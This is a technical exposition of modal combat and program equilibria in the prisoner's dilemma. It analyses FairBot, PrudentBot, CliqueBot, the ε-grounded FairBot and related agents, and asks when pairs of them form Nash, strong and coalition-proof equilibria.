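3. Z therefore cooperates with FairBot, which means that it does not exploit FairBot.

The same three steps work for PrudentBot, because PrudentBot also cooperates only if PA proves that Z cooperates with it. PrudentBot's extra check involving DefectBot can only turn cooperation into defection, so it cannot expose PrudentBot to exploitation.

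A player who faces either agent can therefore get R, P or S, but never T. Row and Column already get R, so neither can gain by switching alone, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Choosing an agent at random would not help, because every possible payoff is at most R, and so is their average.

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) applies the same reasoning to a larger family of programs, which contains FairBot, a slightly generalised PrudentBot and two others, one of which randomises. Any two members of the family cooperate with each other, and no program can do better against a member than mutual cooperation. So every pair from the family is an equilibrium.

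### What the soundness assumption covers

Duclaux and colleagues give the standard reason for believing PA is sound, which is that the whole numbers satisfy PA's axioms and the rules of proof lead from true sentences only to true ones. Their Lean formalisation also covers the step from soundness to unexploitability, for a FairBot with limited proof search. That step works for any proof budget because, if PA is sound, everything the search proves is true, however long it runs.

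FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other because the proofs they look for exist, so they would still cooperate if PA also proved some falsehoods. The equilibrium, however, depends on PA being sound. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, and both agents would cooperate with everyone. Either player could then switch to DefectBot and get a payoff of 3.

Using a consistent theory is not enough to make an agent safe. Suppose we add to PA the axiom □⊥, which means that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, so is the new theory, because a contradiction in it would give a PA proof of PA's consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the new axiom is false, so the theory is not sound. Suppose a FairBot that searches for proofs in this theory plays against an agent that cooperates exactly when □⊥ is true. That agent always defects, but the theory proves that it cooperates,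 so the FairBot cooperates and gets −1.

Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot with this false axiom would still reach mutual cooperation with a FairBot that uses PA+1, even though the two theories contradict each other. An agent's success in cooperating with others is therefore no evidence that it is safe from exploitation.

If players may submit only modal agents, the argument needs only the consistency of PA, PA+1, PA+2 and all the later theories, which is a weaker assumption than full soundness. Suppose PA proves that a modal agent Z cooperates with FairBot. Then Z cooperates at every world of the chain. If the theories are consistent, Z's real action is the same as its action at the high worlds, so Z does cooperate with FairBot. Soundness is needed when players may submit any program.

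None of these theories can prove that FairBot is unexploitable. An agent that cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent cooperates at w0 and defects from w1 on. FairBot cooperates with it at both w0 and w1, so the agent exploits FairBot at w1. Everything PA or PA+1 proves holds at w1, so neither can prove that FairBot is never exploited. For a stronger theory PA+n, an agent that cooperates exactly when PA+n is inconsistent exploits FairBot at a higher world, so PA+n cannot prove it either.

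The discussion under *Is there only one FairBot?* makes a similar distinction for F₂, the variant of FairBot with two boxes. F₂ is unexploitable, but showing this requires using the soundness of PA twice. If F₂ cooperates with Z, PA proves that PA proves that Z cooperates. By soundness, PA proves that Z cooperates, and by soundness again, Z cooperates. PA+1 cannot prove that F₂ is unexploitable, because it cannot even prove that F₂ defects against DefectBot. The players therefore have to trust PA themselves to be confident that their agents are safe.

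### A test for any pair of agents

The order of the payoffs also gives a test for any other pair of agents, X and Y, as long as each player picks one agent without randomising and the rules allow DefectBot.

- **Both cooperate.** The pair is an equilibrium exactly when no admissible agent exploits X or Y, because T is the only payoff above R.
- **One exploits the other.** The pair is never an equilibrium. The exploited player gets S and could get at least P by submitting DefectBot.
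- **Both defect.** The pair is an equilibrium exactly when X and Y each defect against every admissible agent. If Y cooperates with some agent Z, Row can submit Z and get R or T instead of P.

So in every equilibrium without randomisation, either both players get R or both get P. Randomisation allows results in between. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria for a library of eight programs, using the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1. In one, each player randomises among three programs, the probability that both cooperate is 11/18, and each player's expected payoff is 1.5.

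For the four agents in the outcome table, we can apply the test by listing the best replies to each opponent:

| Opponent | Highest payoff against it | Agents that get this payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | DefectBot, PrudentBot |
| DefectBot | 0 | DefectBot, FairBot, PrudentBot |
| FairBot | 2 | CooperateBot, FairBot, PrudentBot |
| PrudentBot | 2 | FairBot, PrudentBot |

A pair is an equilibrium when each agent is a best reply to the other. Five of the sixteen pairs meet this condition:

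- FairBot with FairBot
- FairBot with PrudentBot
- PrudentBot with FairBot
- PrudentBot with PrudentBot
- DefectBot with DefectBot

CooperateBot is in none of the equilibria. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but in either case the other player could switch to DefectBot and get 3. DefectBot and FairBot defect against each other, but DefectBot's player could raise their payoff from 0 to 2 by switching to FairBot. Two DefectBots are an equilibrium because neither player can submit a program that makes the other's DefectBot cooperate.

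If the rules admit every modal agent, these five pairs remain equilibria, but there are also infinitely many others. F₂ is unexploitable and cooperates with itself and with FairBot, so it forms an equilibrium with itself and with FairBot. F₂ and PrudentBot are not an equilibrium, because they defect against each other and the player who submitted F₂ could get 2 by switching to FairBot.

Two copies of CupodBot, which defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, also defect against each other. This is not an equilibrium either, because FairBot exploits CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved this for the versions with limited proof search, where it had been an open problem. They observed that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code produces CupodBot's code. The same swap turns any proof about the agents' actions into an equally long proof about the swapped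 agents. An agent and its swapped version therefore always take opposite actions when they meet, so one of FairBot and CupodBot must exploit the other. FairBot is unexploitable, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Either player in a pair of CupodBots can therefore raise its payoff from 0 to 3 by switching to FairBot.

### The equilibrium is not strict

FairBot with PrudentBot is not a strict equilibrium, because Row can replace FairBot with PrudentBot and still get 2.

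Modal combat has no strict equilibrium. A programmer can always write a second version of a modal agent with different code but the same behavior. Other modal agents respond identically to both versions, so a player can switch between them without changing the payoffs. Even mutual defection, a strict equilibrium of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, is not strict here, because a player facing DefectBot gets 0 with either DefectBot or FairBot. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves do form a strict equilibrium if the rules allow them, because any change to one program's code makes the other defect.

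Some switches that leave the switching player's payoff unchanged lead to another equilibrium, but others do not. For example, when Row submits FairBot, Column can replace PrudentBot with CooperateBot and both programs will still cooperate. But Row can then switch to DefectBot and get 3, which leaves Column with −1. A population of players could drift towards CooperateBot through switches like Column's.

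Unlike the other player, Row loses by switching to CooperateBot. If Row replaces FairBot with CooperateBot, PrudentBot defects, and Row's payoff falls from R to S, or from 2 to −1. If both players submitted PrudentBot, either would lose if they alone switched to CooperateBot.

PrudentBot does not penalise every exploitable agent, however. Consider an agent, which we can call LenientBot (LB), that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates either with LenientBot itself or with CooperateBot:

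LB(Z) = C ↔ □(Z(LB) = C) ∨ □(Z(CB) = C).

PA+1 proves that LenientBot defects against DefectBot, because DefectBot never cooperates. LenientBot therefore passes PrudentBot's DefectBot check, and the two then cooperate by the Löbian circle. So Row can replace FairBot with LenientBot and still get 2.

But LenientBot is exploitable. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot, and PA can prove this, so LenientBot cooperates with TrollBot. TrollBot defects against LenientBot because LenientBot does not cooperate with DefectBot. Column can therefore get 3 by submitting TrollBot after Row's switch. A player facing PrudentBot lowers their payoff by switching to CooperateBot, but they can still switch to some other exploitable programs without lowering it.

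### Admitting programs that are not modal agents

The test asks whether any *admissible* agent exploits a member of the pair, so a mutually cooperating pair can stop being an equilibrium when the rules admit more programs. Barasz and colleagues give an example of an agent for which this matters. JustBot (JB) cooperates with Z exactly when PA proves that Z cooperates with FairBot:

JB(Z) = C ↔ □(Z(FB) = C).

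FairBot's definition has the same right-hand side, so JustBot and FairBot take the same action against every opponent. But they are not equally safe, because FairBot looks for a proof about Z's action against its actual opponent, while JustBot looks for a proof about Z's action against FairBot, even though Z is playing JustBot.

No modal agent can exploit JustBot. JustBot and FairBot act alike against every opponent, and a modal agent must treat two such agents the same way. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent, PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, so the agent also cooperates with JustBot.

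JustBot is a modal agent of rank 1 because it tests its opponent against FairBot, which has rank 0. PA proves that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and hence that JustBot cooperates with FairBot, which is the proof JustBot requires to cooperate with another JustBot. Two JustBots therefore cooperate and are an equilibrium of modal combat, as are JustBot with FairBot and JustBot with PrudentBot.

Now suppose that players may submit any program, including one that compares text. One player submits JustBot, and the other submits a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is exactly FairBot's and defects otherwise. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates. The program defects because JustBot's code is not FairBot's. Its player gets 3 and JustBot's player gets −1. The equilibria that contain JustBot are therefore no longer equilibria when players may submit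 such programs.

FairBot and PrudentBot remain an equilibrium even when a player may switch to a program that is not a modal agent. The proof that they are unexploitable applies to any opponent Z, whether or not Z is a modal agent. The text-comparing program can recognise FairBot's code, but if it defects against FairBot, PA cannot prove that it cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot defects too. Oesterheld's theorem likewise covers games that allow any program, including ones that randomise. If a program defects against FairBot with any positive probability, a sound theory cannot prove that it is certain to cooperate, so FairBot defects against it.

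## Checking that both players cannot gain by switching together

FairBot and PrudentBot are a Nash equilibrium, so they are also a strong one if Row and Column cannot improve their payoffs by replacing both agents at once. *Modal Combat for arbitrary games*, a post on the Alignment Forum, claims that they cannot, giving the pair as an example without a proof. The claim holds for any prisoner's dilemma if each player must pick a single agent, but only for some payoffs if players may pick their agents at random.

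### Switching to another pair of agents

Any two modal agents produce one of the four outcomes in the payoff table. Row and Column start from mutual cooperation, with 2 each. If their new agents also cooperate, nothing changes. The other three outcomes change the payoffs as follows:

| New outcome | Change for Row | Change for Column |
|---|---|---|
| Row defects, Column cooperates | +1 | −3 |
| Row cooperates, Column defects | −3 | +1 |
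| Both defect | −2 | −2 |

At least one player loses in every case, so no joint switch is an improvement, whether that means both players gain or one gains and neither loses. This depends only on the order T > R > P > S, because when one player gets T, the other gets S.

FairBot and PrudentBot are therefore a strong Nash equilibrium when each player picks a single agent. The same argument applies to every other equilibrium in which both agents cooperate, such as two FairBots or two PrudentBots. Two DefectBots are not a strong Nash equilibrium, because their players could switch together to two FairBots and each raise their payoff from 0 to 2.

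### Switching to random choices

Game theorists usually let players choose at random as well. In *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015) define strong equilibrium for finite games in which each player draws a move independently and players compare average payoffs. They call an equilibrium "super strong" if no group of players can switch together so that at least one of them gains and none loses. In modal combat, a player who randomises draws an agent from a list.

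A joint switch to random choices gives each player a weighted average of the four payoffs. The two players' payoffs add up to 2R when both cooperate, T + S when one exploits the other, and 2P when both defect. Suppose that

2R ≥ T + S.

Then no outcome or average of outcomes has a total payoff above 2R, so if one player's average rises above R, the other's must fall below R. FairBot and PrudentBot therefore remain a strong equilibrium, and also a super strong one.

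If the condition fails, both players can gain. Suppose that each submits CooperateBot with probability p and DefectBot otherwise. Each player's average payoff is

p²R + p(1 − p)(T + S) + (1 − p)²P,

and its slope in p is

2pR + (1 − 2p)(T + S) − 2(1 − p)P.

At p = 1, where both players always cooperate, the slope is 2R − (T + S). If this is negative, lowering p slightly raises both payoffs. When defection is rare, the players almost never defect at the same time, and each is the only defector about as often as the other. A player gains T − R when defecting alone and loses R − S when only the other defects. Both therefore gain on average if T − R > R − S, which is the same as 2R < T + S.

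The running example meets the condition (4 ≥ 2), so FairBot and PrudentBot are a strong equilibrium there even when players may randomise. The average payoff simplifies to 2p, so it falls as the players defect more often.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the condition RCA, after Anatol Rapoport, Albert Chammah and Robert Axelrod, and notes that some writers include it in the definition of the prisoner's dilemma. The forum claim needs no qualification under that definition. Kuhn and Moresi's *Pure and Utilitarian Prisoner's Dilemmas* (1995) calls a dilemma pure if mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal even when players may randomise, and impure otherwise.

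When the players have different payoffs, marked here with r for Row and c for Column, the condition for a pure dilemma is

(Tr − Rr)(Tc − Rc) ≤ (Rr − Sr)(Rc − Sc).

Suppose Row has the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, and Column has 10, 2, 1 and 0. The left side is 1 × 8 = 8 and the right side is 3 × 2 = 6, so the condition fails. Row gains 1 when Row is the only defector and loses 3 when Column is the only defector, so Row gains overall if Row defects more than three times as often as Column. Column gains 8 and loses 2 in the corresponding cases, so Column gains overall if Row defects less than four times as often as Column. If Column defects 1% of the time and Row 3.5%, both average slightly more than 2. The players need not defect equally often, and the test works even if their payoffs are in different units.

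### A dilemma in which the pair is not strong

*Modal Combat for arbitrary games* contains its own counterexample, a prisoner's dilemma with a very large temptation payoff:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 10 |
| **Row defects** | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two PrudentBots are still a Nash equilibrium here, and so are FairBot and PrudentBot. Neither agent can be exploited, so a player who switches alone never gets the temptation payoff, however large it is. But 2R is 4 and T + S is 10, so neither pair is a strong equilibrium if players may randomise.

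If each player tosses a fair coin between CooperateBot and DefectBot, the four outcomes are equally likely and each player averages (2 + 10 + 0 + 1)/4 = 3.25. If they cooperate with probability p, each gets

2p² + 10p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 8p − 7p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 4/7, where it equals 23/7, or about 3.29. In the ordinary game, players who randomise independently cannot both do better than that, because they sometimes both cooperate or both defect, and neither player gets 10 in those cases.

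The two players would get 5 each on average if exactly one of them defected every time and each was equally likely to be the defector. In the ordinary game they would need a shared signal to do this, such as a coin both can see, but in modal combat they don't need one, because the agents they draw independently can read each other's source code.

### How independently chosen agents coordinate

Row tosses a coin between two agents, X1 and X2, and Column tosses another between Y1 and Y2. The four agents in the post are:

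| Agent | Cooperates with Z exactly when |
|---|---|
| X1 | □(¬□⊥ → Z(X1) = D) |
| X2 | ¬□(¬□⊥ → Z(X2) = C) |
| Y1 | □(□⊥ → Z(Y1) = C) |
| Y2 | □(□⊥ → Z(Y2) = D) |

On the chain of worlds, where a boxed sentence holds at a world if it holds at all lower ones, these formulas become four rules:

- X1 cooperates at a world if its opponent defects at all lower worlds other than w0.
- X2 cooperates at a world if its opponent defects at some lower world other than w0.
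- Y1 cooperates at w0. At every other world, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates at w0.
- Y2 cooperates at w0. At every other world, it cooperates if its opponent defects at w0.

Take X1 against Y1. At w0 both cooperate. At w1, X1 has no lower world to check except w0, which its rule exempts, so it cooperates again. Y1 cooperates too, because X1 cooperated at w0. At w2, X1 checks w1, finds that Y1 cooperated there, and defects. Y1 still looks only at w0 and goes on cooperating. Nothing changes after that, so X1 exploits Y1. The table shows this match and the other three, with Row's action first:

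| World | X1 and Y1 | X1 and Y2 | X2 and Y1 | X2 and Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0 | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |
| w1 | C, C | C, D | D, D | D, C |
| w2 and above | D, C | C, D | C, D | D, C |

X1 and X2 differ at w0, so Column's agent can distinguish them, and its action at w1 depends on both players' draws. From w2 on, Row's agent takes the opposite of the action Column's agent took at w1. Row ends up exploiting Column if the two numbers match, and Column ends up exploiting Row if they differ.

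*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a contract that works the same way. Two people dispute something they cannot divide, such as custody of a child. Each submits a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2, along with a contract that awards custody to one of them if the numbers match and to the other if they differ. If one party picks 1 or 2 with equal probability, the other cannot influence the odds. Row and Column are in the same position as long as they choose only among these four agents.

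Modal combat does not require Row and Column to submit these agents, and each would gain by submitting DefectBot instead. Column's DefectBot would exploit both X1 and X2 and get 10 every time. Row's would exploit Y2 and reach mutual defection with Y1, for an average of 5.5. The scheme shows that a joint switch from PrudentBot can more than double both payoffs, but it is not an equilibrium.

### Which payoffs are possible, and which are stable

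Theorem 2 of *Modal Combat for arbitrary games* generalises the coordination: in any game, players who choose their modal agents independently can produce any joint probability distribution over the players' actions. In the proof, one player draws an outcome from the desired distribution and submits an agent that encodes it. The agent's actions at the lowest worlds spell out in binary what everyone else should do, and from then on the agent takes its own assigned action. The other players submit agents that read the code and comply. (The printed proof identifies each world by the smallest m for which ¬□ᵐ⊥ holds there, where □ᵐ stands for m boxes in a row. It should be the largest.)

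In the prisoner's dilemma, one world, w0, is enough to set Column's action. Row's agent cooperates at w0 if Column should cooperate and defects if Column should defect, and Column always submits Y1, which copies that action. To get 5 each, Row tosses a coin between an agent with the formula □⊥, which cooperates at w0 and defects afterwards, and one with the formula ¬□⊥, which defects at w0 and cooperates afterwards. This is simpler than the scheme with two coins, but Row could cheat by always submitting the first agent. Theorem 2 shows only which results the players could reach together, not whether they would stick to them.

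Theorem 3 answers that for the 10, 2, 1, 0 game. There is a Nash equilibrium in which each player gets an average of 5. The proof replaces each of the four agents with an infinite series of increasingly demanding versions, numbered from level 0. The level-n version of X1 is

X1ₙ(Z) = C ↔ □(¬□⊥ → Z(X1ₙ) = D) ∧ □(¬□□⊥ → (Z(X2ₖ) = C ∧ X2ₖ(Z) = D)) for every k < n.

The first box is X1's original rule. The rest of the formula requires PA+2 to prove that X2 exploits Z at every lower level. An opponent can therefore exploit X1 at level n only if X2 exploits that opponent at every level below n. X2, Y1 and Y2 have similar extra tests, each using the lower levels of its partner. These tests depend on how a third agent fares against the opponent, which the definition of a modal agent doesn't directly allow, but Barasz and colleagues proved that any agent defined this way is equivalent to a modal agent.

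The extra tests leave the original matches unchanged. Any version of X1 exploits any version of Y1 and loses to any version of Y2, and X2 does the opposite. Row chooses X1 or X2 with equal probability and then picks level n with probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ. Column does the same with Y1 and Y2. Each player then has an even chance of getting 10 or 0.

Suppose Row now submits some other modal agent, X′. Every boxed sentence holds at w0, so X′ takes the same action there against every opponent. If it cooperates at w0, every version of Y2 defects against it, and if it defects at w0, every version of Y1 does. X′ can therefore exploit only one of the two series. Say that it exploits versions of Y2, the highest of them at level n. Row's payoffs are then at most:

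| Column's agent | Probability | Row's highest possible payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Y1 below level n | ½(1 − 0.9ⁿ) | 0 |
| Y1 at level n or above | ½ × 0.9ⁿ | 1 |
| Y2 up to level n | ½(1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹) | 10 |
| Y2 above level n | ½ × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ | 2 |

The 0 comes from the extra tests, because Y2 at level n cooperates only with agents that Y1 exploits at all lower levels. Multiplying out and adding gives

5(1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹) + 0.9ⁿ⁺¹ + ½ × 0.9ⁿ = 5 − 3.1 × 0.9ⁿ.

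The post gives the coefficient as 3.15 instead of 3.1, but both are positive, so the bound is still below 5 and the conclusion holds. If there is no highest level, Row loses to every version of Y1 and gets at most 5. The same counting argument applies if X′ exploits versions of Y1 instead.

The post leaves Column's case to the reader. It differs slightly from Row's because one agent can exploit both X1 and X2, as DefectBot does at level 0. Such an agent can exploit both at only one level, because the extra tests make it lose to both at every lower level and make both defect against it at every higher level. Column then gets at most 0.9ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ⁺¹, which is never above 1.9. If Column's agent exploits only one of the two series, a count like Row's gives at most 5 − 3.05 × 0.9ⁿ, or 5 if there is no highest level.

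This equilibrium is also strong. Exactly one player defects in every match, so the two payoffs always add up to 10, and no outcome of the game has a higher total. Modal combat with these payoffs therefore has a strong equilibrium, although FairBot and PrudentBot do not form one.

Braggion and colleagues show that if two players randomise in a strong equilibrium of a finite game, all the outcomes that can arise between the moves they use must lie on one straight line when plotted as pairs of payoffs. They prove that almost no finite games satisfy this condition. Their result does not strictly apply to the equilibrium in Theorem 3, which uses infinitely many agents, but that equilibrium's only outcomes, (10, 0) and (0, 10), also lie on a straight line.

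### Why the better equilibrium needs unbounded rank

The infinite series of agents is necessary because, by Theorem 4 of *Modal Combat for arbitrary games*, a Nash equilibrium of the 10, 2, 1, 0 game can give either player more than 2 on average only if the players use modal agents of unboundedly high rank.

Suppose that Row gets more than 2 on average and that there is a limit to the rank of Row's agents. Let X be an agent of Row's with the highest rank. In an equilibrium, all the agents that a player draws from must have the same average payoff, so X also averages more than 2. X must therefore exploit some agent Y that Column uses. Column could replace Y with an agent Y′ that defects against X and gets the same results as Y against the rest of Row's agents. Column would then do better, because its payoff against X would rise from 0 to at least 1.

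Row's other agents could prevent this only by treating Y′ differently from Y, which would require testing how their opponent acts against X. A modal agent can run such a test only against agents of lower rank than its own, and none of Row's agents has a higher rank than X, so none of them can detect Y′. If Row draws from infinitely many agents, Y′ may get different results from Y against some of them, but Column can make the probability of meeting one of those as small as needed. In Theorem 3, however, agents at higher levels can always detect the cheating, and the levels above any given level are together nine times as likely as that level.

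Kalai and colleagues get the same payoffs from a finite set of programs, because they choose which programs are available. In their example, which is almost the same game, two players each fight or relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both relinquish, they get nothing. Each player submits a device that specifies a number, a fallback action and a lottery over the outcomes. If the lotteries match, the two numbers together determine the result. Otherwise, both devices take their fallback action, which here is to fight. In equilibrium the players get 5 each on average, because no available device can specify the same lottery as the other and then fight after losing it. Modal combat allows a program that does this, Y′.

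Strong equilibrium may be too demanding a test for the 10, 2, 1, 0 game. Moreno and Wooders (1996) object that it counts a group's joint switch against an equilibrium even if the group's members would not stick to the switch. For example, if both players switch to a fair coin between CooperateBot and DefectBot, each averages 3.25, but either could then average 5.5 by submitting DefectBot for certain. Coalition-proof equilibrium is a weaker concept that counts only stable switches, which for two players means switches to another Nash equilibrium. By Theorem 4, no equilibrium with agents of bounded rank gives either player more than the 2 they already get from FairBot and PrudentBot, so under this weaker test only equilibria with agents of unbounded rank, like the one in Theorem 3, count against the pair.

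## What provability adds over matching or running the other program

A much simpler program, which uses no logic, formed a strong equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma decades before FairBot and PrudentBot did.

### Matching the other program's text

CliqueBot, which McAfee described in 1984 and Howard in 1988, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) traces the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

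If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 0. Mutual cooperation is also Pareto optimal, so two CliqueBots meet the same conditions for a strong Nash equilibrium as FairBot and PrudentBot.

Matching supports many other outcomes too. Tennenholtz proves that in any game, a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could get by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is P. In an interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld describes a deal in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, the first player averages 0.8 and the second 2.4. Each program defects unless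 the other player has submitted the agreed program, so the first player cannot gain by backing out. This unequal deal is also a strong equilibrium, because any further gain for one player would come at the other's expense.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard's and McAfee's versions would defect against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory. Even a difference in wording leads to defection. In Oesterheld's example, one player writes "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but this is harder if they write their programs at different times or if the programs also have other jobs to do.

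A programmer could instead give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents. Barasz and colleagues object that the programmers would then have to decide in advance who deserves cooperation, and the program could not decide for itself. Each programmer would also have to make sure that every listed program cooperates with the version of CliqueBot that contains the list.

FairBot and PrudentBot need no such arrangement. Neither definition mentions the other, and the two follow different policies, since FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and PrudentBot defects against it. They still cooperate with each other, because each can prove what its own definition requires from the other's code. A FairBot written in BASIC would likewise cooperate with one written as a formula of recursion theory.

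Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. Barasz and colleagues state that it is sufficient for the two theories to share a common core. Both theories must prove everything the core proves, Löb's theorem must hold for the core, and the core must be able to prove how the two agents' actions depend on each other.

The definition of strong equilibrium does not capture this advantage. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist found it strange that research on robust program equilibria had no formal solution concept for robustness. Part of robustness is easy to formalise as the requirement that a program treat two opponents alike if they provably act alike. Modal agents meet this requirement, unlike CliqueBot. But DefectBot also meets it, so meeting it does not guarantee that a program will cooperate with anyone.

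### Running the other program

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the resulting action. If both players submit such a program, each runs the other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop with the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against the ε-grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's action. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

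When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on until one of these runs cooperates outright. Every earlier run then copies that cooperation, so both programs are certain to cooperate, however small ε is. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 99 when ε is 0.01.

If ε is too large, however, defecting against the program becomes profitable. In the running example, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. A player who cooperates with probability a, against an opponent who cooperates with probability b, therefore averages 3b − a. Suppose that Z cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot with probability q. The simulated Z gets the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability q. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and Z's player averages

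3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with q to a maximum of 2 when Z always cooperates. If ε is above 2/3, DefectBot gets 3ε, which is more than 2. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore an equilibrium when ε is at most 2/3. Oesterheld gives the same limit in his 2022 note on compatibility, where every payoff is one point higher.

In some other prisoner's dilemmas, no value of ε works. Suppose the payoffs are 10, 2, 1 and 0, so that two players who each toss a fair coin average 3.25. If Z tosses a fair coin, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates slightly more than half the time, so Z's player averages more than 3.25, compared with 2 from mutual cooperation. The ε-grounded FairBot defects only about as often as Z does, which is too weak a deterrent when the temptation payoff is this high. FairBot and PrudentBot avoid this problem because they defect against any program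 that is not certain to cooperate.

Simulation does have a practical advantage over proof. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output, but another program can still run the network.

With three players, the simple version of simulation can run forever if ε is below 1/2. Each program has two opponents to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, which is then more than one. Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so that all the simulations stop at the same depth. If the players share a source of random numbers, their programs can support any outcome that gives every player more than the minimum in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues prove that without a shared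 source, simulation cannot support every outcome that matching can.

Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because a completed simulation is itself a proof of what a program does. But a proof about a program need not retrace the program's steps. FairBot and PrudentBot can each prove that the other cooperates without first running the other's proof search to the end. They can therefore handle the circular dependence between their decisions without randomness, and so without ever cooperating with a program that defects against them. In contrast, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

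### Which of these programs cooperate with each other

If a robust program is meant to cooperate with programs that other people have written, it should also cooperate with programs that work differently. Oesterheld's 2022 note examines whether CliqueBot, FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, a modified PrudentBot and a program called CIMCIC cooperate with one another. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the others.

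For example, in the match between FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot, let φ be the sentence "the ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate with FairBot".

1. If PA proves φ, FairBot cooperates, by its definition.
2. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. PA can verify both steps, so it proves □φ → φ.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ, so both programs cooperate.

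CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation") cooperates when PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against the ε-grounded FairBot, this conditional follows directly from the opponent's code, so the proof does not need Löb's theorem.

With unlimited proof search, CIMCIC is FairBot in another form, by the same world-by-world argument as for Payor's condition.

The original PrudentBot defects against the ε-grounded FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The ε-grounded FairBot usually copies PrudentBot's defection, so PrudentBot's player averages 3ε and the other player averages −ε. Each would have received 2 if both programs had cooperated.

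Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot only requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. It cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot when θ is at most 1 − ε. With θ = 0.9, for example, it cooperates for any ε up to 0.1. One proposition in Oesterheld's note wrongly counts θ = 1 − ε as a failure, but its proof and the main theorem treat it as a success.

If ε is also above 0 and at most 2/3, any two of the four programs cooperate in equilibrium, and in the running example all these equilibria are strong. Programmers who rely on proofs don't have to agree on a program's text, but they still need some common expectations, because whoever writes the modified PrudentBot has to guess how much unconditional cooperation others will build into their programs.

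### The case for PrudentBot over FairBot

The equilibrium gives no reason to prefer PrudentBot to FairBot, because each gets 2 against either one. The reason to prefer PrudentBot is that it gets 3 against CooperateBot, while FairBot gets 2. Binmore argued in the 1980s that rational players should be able to exploit an opponent's bad play. Barasz and colleagues make a similar point with their example of the cold virus, but add that one might well negotiate with a virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. Defecting is therefore the right response only if the opponent's action does not depend on one's own.

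A CooperateBot from a strategic opponent may be part of a larger plan. Oesterheld described to Filan a player who chooses at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot. As a modal agent, the second program cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. The payoffs against the two programs are:

| | Against CooperateBot | Against the second program |
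|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 |

PrudentBot gains one point in the first case and loses two in the second, so it does better on average only if CooperateBot is more than twice as likely as the second program. Oesterheld thought that such schemes would be rare in an actual tournament. He guessed that perhaps 30% of the entries would not work, and that a player should usually try to exploit them.

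Oesterheld also called PrudentBot's DefectBot check "hacky". A player wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player defected, but the check shows only how the opponent treats DefectBot, which is a different program. He and Filan discussed a more direct test, in which a program tries to prove "if I defect, my opponent will cooperate" and defects if it succeeds.

*Yet More Modal Combat*, an online post, proposes another agent that considers only its own match. A commenter suggested the name TemptedBot. It uses a weak theory and a strong one, for which we can take PA and PA+1:

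- If PA proves that the opponent cooperates, TemptedBot defects.
- If PA does not prove this but PA+1 does, TemptedBot cooperates.
- If neither theory proves it, TemptedBot defects.

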